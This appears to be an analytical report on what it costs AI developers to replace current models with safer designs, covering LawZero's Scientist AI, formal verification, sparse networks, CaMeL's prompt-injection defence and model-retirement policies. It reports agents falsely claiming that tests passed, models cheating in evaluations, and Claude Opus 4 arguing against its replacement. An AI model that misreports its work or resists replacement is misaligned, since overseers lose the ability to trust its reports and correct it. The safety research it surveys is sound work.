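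A low share is realistic for very large disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. That is about an eighth of the damage in the example.

The company also counts some costs that aren't losses to the world. When a customer leaves for a rival, the rival gains the revenue the developer loses, and the world loses only as much as the customer's new product is worse. If customers could move to an equally good and safer model, most of the $45 billion cost of delay would not be a loss to the world. The new design would then cost the world about $14 billion and prevent $19 billion of harm, so replacing the model would become worthwhile. But if the rival's model had the same fault, the danger would remain after customers switched.

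Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This lets its directors use a larger $s$ than a profit-maximising company would, but doesn't specify how large. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

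### Why an established design is hard to leave

New designs are expensive to research and switch to, partly because so few people have worked on them. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices, sometimes made for reasons that no longer matter, determine which options are cheap today.

W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Imagine customers who arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Each customer gains an extra amount $r$ for every earlier customer who made the same choice, because engineers improve the things people use. Someone who would prefer B by an amount $g$ on equal terms will still choose A once

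$$n_A - n_B > \frac{g}{r}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier customers. A few early choices, perhaps made by chance, can give A this lead. From then on everybody chooses A and the lead only grows, even if B would have been better with the same amount of work.

In AI, $g$ would be the value a developer places on a safer design, and the lead would be the nine years of work by thousands of researchers on transformers since 2017. Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in ability. Nobody has measured what proportion of those improvements work only for the current design. If most do, $r$ is large and a developer would have to value safety highly to switch. The lead matters much less if most of them would work for any large network.

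Robin Cowan applied the theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). The US Navy chose light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, because it needed compact reactors for its submarines. When the American government wanted civilian nuclear power quickly, manufacturers already had experience with that design. Subsidies helped sell it at home and in Europe, and each sale gave its makers more practice. Light-water reactors came to dominate the world market, although some engineers thought gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have been better for power stations.

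The reactor story is a warning about choosing a design in a hurry, but Canada is an exception. It developed its own heavy-water reactors with government money and still runs them. AI developers also have many more chances to change course than electricity companies, because they train new models every few months, while power stations are built to last for decades. They are tied to the current design by knowledge and hardware.

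In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were held back for decades because ordinary processors ran them too slowly, even though researchers had worked out the main methods by the end of the 1980s. In 2012, a team at Google needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips, which had been designed for video games.

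Transformers suit those chips very well because they can process all the words of a passage at once during training. Companies then designed newer chips with transformers in mind, which makes it harder for an unusual network to compete. Hooker's argument applies mainly to changing the network's structure and is a much weaker objection to changing the training objective.

Some economists doubt that people often stay trapped with an inferior technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the usual example, the QWERTY keyboard, rests on poor evidence. If a better option is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can make money by helping people switch. AI developers change their networks when it makes their models more capable, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. The objection is fair but weaker for safety, because nobody can make much money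 by paying for the switch if outsiders receive most of the benefit of a safer design.

### Whether AI agents can make a new design cheaper

Developers increasingly use AI agents to do their research, so the cost of a new design could fall substantially. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may be due to OpenAI's staff getting better at choosing what to delegate.

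Success rates varied widely around this average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for customers. Developers would have to rewrite much of that software for a new design, while retraining the old design needs plenty of monitoring and little new code. Agents therefore help more with retraining, which was already cheaper.

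A new design also needs new ideas. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could produce them (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not been exposed to, and paid for thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

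These results are compatible because OpenAI measured success on tasks that a researcher had already defined, while Epoch AI left the agents to find the idea themselves. Inventing a safer training objective for frontier models is surely harder than matching one new training method.

The gap may not last. OpenAI staff told interviewers that people had come up with the sampled ideas from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models came out less than three months apart.

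Even excellent agents would reduce only part of the cost. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast thinking would only make the project twice as fast. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need computing power as well as labour. The evaluators at METR estimated a larger effect, according to The Rundown AI. They found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (with a range of 1.5 to 2.8) and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though agents help most with clearly defined tasks.

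AI agents speed up work on the current design as well as on alternatives. If a thousand researchers with agents improve transformers while fifty with agents work on an alternative, the alternative may never catch up. Cheaper research reduces the cost of a new design, but the design can catch up only if the developer also moves people and chips to it.

In Epoch AI's test, the agents' write-ups overstated their results, which is the same fault the billing agent had. A company that wanted to replace a model for filing false reports would be relying on similar models' reports to judge whether the replacement worked. Staff would have to check the important experiments themselves, which would reduce the savings.

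OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. A developer might reasonably consider waiting for that system and letting it do the redesign, but the old model would stay in use in the meantime. In the invented example, the new design would prevent about $6 billion of expected harm a year. Waiting a year would therefore be worthwhile only if it cut the cost of the new design by at least that much, from a total of $14 billion excluding the cost of delay.

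## How far the proposed safer designs have got

These costs apply only if a developer has a safer design to adopt. Researchers have proposed several, ranging from a theory with no working system to software that a company could build around its current model. None matches a frontier model on general work, and the only one that comes close contains a frontier model.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would estimate how likely claims are to be true and would pursue no goals, which should prevent the hidden drives that Bengio expects imitation and reinforcement learning to produce. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and an inference component would use those theories to answer questions.

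Both parts follow the rules of probability. The weight of a theory $T$, given data $D$, depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the data. The answer to a question $y$ is an average over the theories:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(T)\,P(D \mid T), \qquad P(y \mid D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid T)$$

Suppose the billing agent reports that all tests passed, and 95% of such reports are true, but the log contains no test command. The command would be missing 1% of the time if the report were true and 95% of the time if it were false, so the chance that the report is true falls from 95% to about 17%. If the next billing run has a 2% chance of failing after a true report and a 30% chance after a false one, the system would estimate the risk of failure at about 25%.

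An ordinary language model trained on records of agents' work might learn that agents usually write "all tests passed", and write it too, whether or not it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out LawZero's 2026 version of the design, proposes rewriting the data before training to try to prevent this, a step LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs go in as facts. Most other text goes in as a statement somebody made, with the source and date. The agent's report becomes "the agent wrote 'all tests passed'", and the system has to estimate separately whether the tests passed.

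A neural network called the Predictor supplies the probabilities. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it is asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and answers 0.05. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements such as "the test server was down". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system averages over several explanations, which people can also read and check.

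LawZero's other main requirement is that training must not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Its example is a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. A Predictor trained on a fixed set of past data isn't rewarded for making its predictions come true in this way, although it can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

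The rule also stops developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor based on their effects after release. Commercial developers would find that hard to accept. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o partly because the users who tried it liked it, and most companies would want to know whether users like their products.

### LawZero's safety case

The 2026 paper also argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Designers first name a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how much the system may add to its risk. A Predictor is dangerous if it would exceed that limit even with a safety check on its answers. The paper then sorts all possible Predictors into groups according to how large their training error is, and proves that

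$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions and takes only a few lines to prove. The substantive argument is about why $R$ and $C$ should be small. The paper says $R$ is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Its example is a chatbot that makes 100 healthy users severely ill over many conversations. If that took 100 harmful replies to each user, the Predictor would have to wrongly pass all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them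 is $0.01^{10000}$, or $10^{-20000}$. $C$ should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards dangerous ones.

The reassuring number depends on errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A network that wrongly treats one manipulative phrase as harmless will make the same mistake with every user, so a single misconception could account for thousands of the errors. $R$ is also very hard to measure because it describes networks with random weights, almost none of which predict well enough to belong in the same group as a finished model. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly. Testers could disprove a low estimate of $R$ by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

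Critics also worry that a very accurate predictor might develop a hidden planner. The paper argues that such a planner would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to keep understating harm, in a coordinated way, while predicting well everywhere else. Training would penalise those understatements with no offsetting reward. This is a good reason to expect less deception than from a model trained to please its raters, but it isn't conclusive. The paper acknowledges that the network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and the Explainer would miss those.

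LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

The practical gaps are larger than the theoretical ones. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it reports no trained system. Nobody can therefore say how capable a Scientist AI would be or what it would cost to run, though the Explainer will add to that cost because each careful answer needs several runs of the network. LawZero's research page features one experiment, but it tested existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not the new design. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, and the model could often identify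 which sentence it was. This result is relevant to evaluation awareness.

### The guardrail that LawZero plans to build first

LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' agents. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that "maybe at the end" LawZero would have a totally new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026.

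The guardrail compares the risk of harm $H$ if an answer goes out with the risk if it doesn't:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of an answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were otherwise 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7. Any sensible threshold would be much lower, so the system would withhold the figure.

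With an agent, the same method would score each proposed action. The billing agent's report, with its 17% chance of being true, would go to a person instead of to the customer. But the safety case assumes that withholding an answer is cautious, and stopping an agent isn't always. An agent halted halfway through moving customer records could leave both copies unusable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that agents would need a safe default action, which somebody has to design for each kind of work.

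LawZero says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor, but customers will notice a trade-off when the guardrail is wrong. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one it stops. Better predictions reduce this ratio, but the guardrail has to predict the consequences of a frontier agent's actions about as well as the agent can. LawZero has far less money than the companies that build the agents.

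LawZero has more resources than it used to. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, Be Giant reports. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin he could see it growing to 100 within a year. LawZero (2026) reports that NVIDIA donated computing that month for training and testing core components, and that Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September. In his October letter, Bengio put the governments' commitment at more than $200 million and said LawZero had a plan to secure billions more. $200 million pays for about two days of computing at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending.

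That is enough to find out whether the idea works in a small model. Even if it worked, LawZero's guardrail would patch existing models rather than replace them. A useful first test would be to run it alongside the monitors that developers already have, on the same agents. OpenAI's specialised monitor caught nearly all the successful sabotage in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, so the guardrail would have to do better, or do as well without sharing the faults of the models it watches.

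### Guaranteed safe AI

The case for Scientist AI depends on training having gone well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, instead proposes proving what a system will do, however its AI was trained. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within the specification if the world model is accurate.

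Suppose an AI runs the pump for a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never contain less than 10. Every minute the AI chooses an inflow $u$ of 0 to 10 litres, and people draw off an unpredictable amount $d$ of 2 to 5 litres.

- **World model:** $h' = h + u - d$, where $h$ is the level now and $h'$ is the level a minute later.
- **Specification:** $10 \le h \le 100$ at all times.
- **Verifier:** it checks the extremes. If people draw the most they can, the tank must keep 10 litres, so $h + u - 5 \ge 10$. If they draw the least, it must not overflow, so $h + u - 2 \le 100$. An inflow is therefore safe when $15 - h \le u \le 102 - h$.

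When the tank holds 12 litres, for example, the AI must add at least 3. Every level from 10 to 100 litres allows at least one safe inflow, so a tank that starts within the limits will stay within them as long as the pump follows the rule. A small program called a gatekeeper can enforce the rule by passing on the AI's safe choices and replacing any unsafe one with the smallest safe inflow. The tank wouldn't overflow even if the AI were an opaque network with bad motives.

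The water proof covers every level and every pattern of use, which is the kind of assurance Russell wants and testing can't supply. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), points out that an evaluation tries a finite set of questions and samples a model's answers. It argues that methods which leave pretrained models intact help incrementally but cannot ensure safety, even in combination.

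Then a pipe bursts, and 20 litres drain away in a minute. The tank can run dry even though the proof is still valid, because the world model ruled out such a leak. Andrew Dickson makes the general objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about a mathematical description, and that nobody has an accurate enough description of people, cities or living cells. Specifications are just as hard to write. "Never do anything the customer would object to" is hard to state precisely, unlike "never mark a test as passed unless the test server reports a pass".

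Supporters reply that the world model can include uncertainty, and that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens. In the example, a flow meter would show 20 litres where the model predicts at most 5, and the system would sound an alarm and switch to a simpler backup. This is a good answer when the first surprise is survivable, but it doesn't help much if the AI's first unexpected action is to leak a company's data.

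Engineers have proved useful properties of small networks. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a method called Reluplex to check 300-neuron networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that a network would give the right kind of warning over a range of positions and speeds. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but only for narrow properties that someone can write down exactly.

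ARIA set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its first director. It planned to use advanced AI to help write world models and proofs, then put gatekeepers around AI in particular fields, such as running an electricity grid. By the end of 2025 ARIA had dropped a planned second phase of the machine-learning strand and moved its effort towards the mathematical tools, partly because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly at formal work. The programme now depends on frontier models for some of its progress, so it cannot replace them. It was also designed to produce safeguards for one field at a time, not for a general assistant that works in all of them.

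### Networks that people can read

A proof does not cover the AI's internal workings, but a developer might prefer a network whose workings people can follow. If the billing agent claimed that its tests had passed without running them, an engineer could then find the part of the network responsible.

Ordinary networks are hard to interpret because each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

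The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on that task. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in a sentence or two. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. When the researchers removed these few connections from the full network, it could no longer do the task. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

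A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, sparse models are two and a half to four years behind. The sparse equivalent of a model that cost $500 million to train would cost at least $50 billion. The researchers also had trouble keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao told *MIT Technology Review* that within a few years OpenAI might have a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

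Matching quotation marks is much simpler than deception, and nobody knows whether a plan to mislead a customer would also involve only a dozen connections or half the network. Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to learn which patterns to look for, not to sell them in place of current models. They have begun linking sparse models to ordinary ones so that the readable network helps explain the other. This would make repairs better informed, even if the sparse models aren't competitive.

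Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, accepts a looser kind of readability so that it can build a larger model. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and passes its internal activity through a layer of concepts, many of which people have named. Users can see which concepts contributed to each piece of output and turn some of them down. The company says the model reaches about 90% of the capability of comparable models while using less training data. That is a far smaller loss of capability, but users see only which concepts were active, not how the network computed them. Some of the output also bypasses the named concepts, so an unnamed concept could still do harm. The comparison is also with other small models, which frontier models surpassed long ago.

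### LeCun's objective-driven systems

The planner that LeCun proposed in 2022 chooses the action $a$ whose predicted result $\hat{s}$ has the lowest total cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left[ C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}(a)) + C_{\text{guard}}(\hat{s}(a)) \right]$$

The first cost function measures how far the result is from the goal. The second penalises breaking limits that engineers set in advance, such as a rule that a robot arm must not swing towards a person.

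LeCun favours predicting consequences with networks that forecast an abstract summary of a scene and ignore details that don't matter, like the movement of leaves. The clearest test so far is V-JEPA 2, which his former colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. They trained a network with about 1.2 billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. They installed it on arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data and gave it a picture of the result they wanted. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time, and took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

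This is impressive for so little robot data, but the experiment tested only half of the formula. The sole objective was to match the picture, with no $C_{\text{guard}}$, so the result does not show whether fixed limits hold when a planner has a strong incentive to get around them. V-JEPA 2 also cannot write a report or a program by itself.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company in Paris that builds world models. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said at the time that it would begin with fundamental research and that commercial uses could take years, so investors were funding research and had no product to test.

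Russell's objection to fixed objectives applies fully here. If the guard cost leaves something out, a good planner will find the gap, and if the world model is wrong, the planner will break a limit without predicting it. LeCun replies that engineers can improve the limits step by step, as they did with jet engines. That worked for jet engines because an engine, unlike a planner, doesn't search for ways around its safety checks.

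### Separating instructions from data

A developer that can't wait for a new kind of network can change the software that surrounds its existing one. The most developed example addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an agent obeys them. Language models are prone to this because the user's request and the attacker's text arrive in the same stream of tokens.

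Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the user's instructions separate from untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and an attacker has tampered with the meeting notes.

1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that will open the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
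2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts those details. It has no access to any tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes has nothing to act on.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. If the address came from the notes and its owner has no right to the document, it stops and asks the user.

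Without the last two steps, an attacker still couldn't change the plan but could replace Bob's address with another one, and the agent would send the document to a stranger.

On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It also used a little under three times as many tokens. These drawbacks are better measured than those of any other design here, and many companies would accept them for an agent that handles money or private files.

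The design works less well when an agent can't plan ahead. If a user says "do what this email asks", for example, the first model has to write a program without knowing what the email says. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each click depends on what appeared after the last. It reports that these agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. The design also needs someone to write the security rules, and users who get too many requests for approval will start approving everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Operating systems have the same problems, but people still find file permissions useful.

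CaMeL protects against attacks by outsiders, but much of the case against current models is about what they do on their own. A model inclined to overstep its authority could write a program that does so. CaMeL's rules would still block any action they cover, whether it originated with an attacker or the model, but they would not stop the model from putting a false sentence in a summary.

*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) uses similar means against a fault closer to the billing agent's. Fixed software controls the job, and the language model only supplies drafts. A program checks each draft, and the job continues only if the draft passes. If it fails, the software sends the error message back and the model tries again, up to a set limit. The model can't declare its own work finished, so its claim that the tests passed would have no effect. On three coding tasks with 13 small models,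 this method raised the success rate by as much as 66 percentage points while using 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation. A frontier model has less room to improve on such short tasks. The method works only where a program can check the result, but there is little reason not to use it in those cases.

### Models that do less

Another way to make a model more reliable is to give it fewer things to do. TypeSafe AI takes this approach with Jev, which it announced in September 2026 after two years of secret work. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* explains that software sends Jev a description of a situation and a question of a fixed type, and gets back a value and a probability instead of free text. Jev can choose between options, score something against a set of criteria, or estimate whether a statement is true.

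The billing company could send Jev the log, ask whether the tests ran and passed, and use its own code to write the report. Jev has no way to add a reassuring paragraph. It could still give the wrong probability, and AI Engineer notes that customers need to test its accuracy on their own tasks. But a wrong probability is easier to catch. If Jev gives a thousand statements an 80% chance of being true, anyone with the records can check whether about 800 of them are.

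Querying TypeSafe's Jev looks a lot like asking LawZero's Predictor a question, but any model can be made to output a probability. LawZero's safety case depends on how the Predictor is trained. TypeSafe trains Jev with a form of reinforcement learning that aims at well-calibrated decisions. Whether this would meet LawZero's requirements depends on whether the rewards ever reflect what happened after a decision.

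TypeSafe AI claims that its narrow model, Jev, is 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper than a conventional language model (Ferreira, 2026, *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*). Even with a tenth of that advantage, Jev would make sense for jobs such as sorting invoices, where companies now pay a general model to produce one word. But Jev can't repair a billing program, so a company still needs a coding agent for that. Narrow models reduce how often people use a frontier model, and so how often something can go wrong, but they don't replace it for the open-ended work where its faults are most dangerous.

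### How the designs compare

The designs that could offer the most protection are the furthest from being usable. Scientist AI is the only one aimed directly at hidden goals in a general system, and LawZero has not yet shown a working version. CaMeL and Thompson's checks are ready to use because they don't change the model, but this also means they don't fix its flaws.

| Design | Failure it should prevent | Largest demonstration | Known cost | General work |
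|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Hidden goals and deception | None published; first products due in 2027 | Unknown | Not shown |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Any breach of a written specification | Proofs about narrow control systems | A world model and specification for each use | No |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Faults nobody can see inside the network | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | No |
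| Steerling-8B | The same, less completely | 8 billion parameters | About 10% of capability, by the company's estimate | Only at the level of small models |
| Objective-driven systems | Actions that break fixed limits | Robot arms placing objects, without the limits | About 16 seconds of planning per movement | No |
| CaMeL | Obeying an attacker's hidden instructions | 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% unprotected | Nearly three times the tokens | Close to the model inside it, if the task can be planned in advance |
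| Jev | Unchecked free-text answers | A product in early access | Cheaper than a language model, by the company's account | No |

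## How users, competitors and law affect the choice

Even if one of these designs were ready and a developer had decided to pay for it, the company would still have to persuade its customers to switch. It would also have to stay in business while rivals kept selling the old kind of model.

### The slow retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman promised ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). Some subscribers had said they needed time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI (2026) says this feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier style.

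On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but given ChatGPT's large user base, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them built their own versions before the deadline (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

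Organisations kept access to GPT-4o for longer. OpenAI let business and education customers use it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Companies whose software calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can use GPT-4o's last two versions until January 14, 2027, about 17 months after OpenAI first tried to take the model away from ChatGPT users.

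OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because its newer models had caught up and most people had moved on, and it didn't present the decision as a safety measure. The retirement still matters for safety, because the qualities people loved in GPT-4o were close to its faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes a complacent, people-pleasing style, and OpenAI had rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for flattery. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because a model that pleases people so well gives them a reason to resist its retirement.

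That seems unfair to people who just wanted to finish a story with a familiar tool. But a developer that uses training to remove a fault its customers enjoy should expect to lose some of them. The billing agent is an easier case because users would not campaign to keep false test reports.

### Notice periods and retesting

Developers retire models all the time, and their published terms let them do it fairly quickly.

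| Company | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months, ending January 14, 2027 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, ending November 30, 2026 |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, ending December 1, 2026 |

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's API customers half the notice that its policy promises for generally available models, and didn't give a reason. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in an August copy, promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. Microsoft normally sets a model's retirement date 18 months after launch, but it also reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency if it finds a security problem. So these policies wouldn't make a developer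 that found a dangerous fault wait six months to retire the model.

Google has gone furthest in making replacement quick. In a May 2026 copy of its cloud policy, Google says only that it will announce a retirement date once the next stable version is out. On October 8, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and began sending customers' requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so their software kept running. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists the same change for Gemini 2.5 Pro on December 1 and for Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, nine weeks after Argon's release.

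A developer could take an unsafe model out of service in a day by redirecting its requests to another model, but this could spread a fault just as fast. Google redirects requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that cheated most often in Gray Swan's tests. The two older models may have been no better, but customers who didn't ask for the change would have little reason to check the new model for faults.

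OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. Google warns that changes are hard to predict without testing. The *Gemini migration guide* also recommends a load test to check that the new model can handle the customer's traffic, then repeatedly rewriting prompts or fine-tuning if performance has dropped. The billing company would have to rerun old repair jobs, look for new kinds of mistake and perhaps revise the program that checks the agent's reports.

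Customers who have fine-tuned a model lose more. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the underlying model, and from January 6, 2027 it will stop even existing customers from starting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform. A company with a customised GPT-4.1 will lose it eight days later, when it can no longer use that platform to make a replacement.

All of these customers are switching between models that take and return text. If a developer replaced its coding agent with something like LawZero's Predictor, which returns probabilities, customers would have to rebuild their software rather than retest it, and many would consider a competitor. If the developer instead retrained its model from scratch on safer data, customers would have no more trouble than with an ordinary upgrade.

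### Keeping the old weights

A developer can withdraw a model without destroying it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

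Anthropic gives four reasons for caution about retiring models: users get attached to them, researchers lose the chance to study them, the models may, "most speculatively", have interests of their own, and replacing them may be unsafe. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values, and it misbehaved if the scenario left it no ethical way to object. If that carries over to real use, a model's replacement is one of the times it is most likely to do something dangerous.

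Saving a model's weights makes replacing it less risky, because the company can bring the old model back if the new one turns out worse. The old model doesn't stay available to users in the meantime, however. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. Saved weights can also be stolen, so a company that withdrew a model it considered too dangerous would have to guard the weights for as long as it kept them.

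### Two developers and a safer design

A company can't control its rivals the way it can manage its own customers. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each keep the present design or switch to a safer one. A switch by either company is worth $s$ to each of them, because a disaster caused by one would bring regulation and public anger on both. Switching costs $c$. A company that switches alone also loses $\ell$ worth of customers to its rival, say because the safer model is less capable.

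With $s = 4$, $c = 3$ and $\ell = 5$ (invented numbers, in any unit of money), the results compared with neither switching are:

| | B switches | B keeps the old design |
|---|---|---|
| **A switches** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 9 |
| **A keeps the old design** | A gets 9, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

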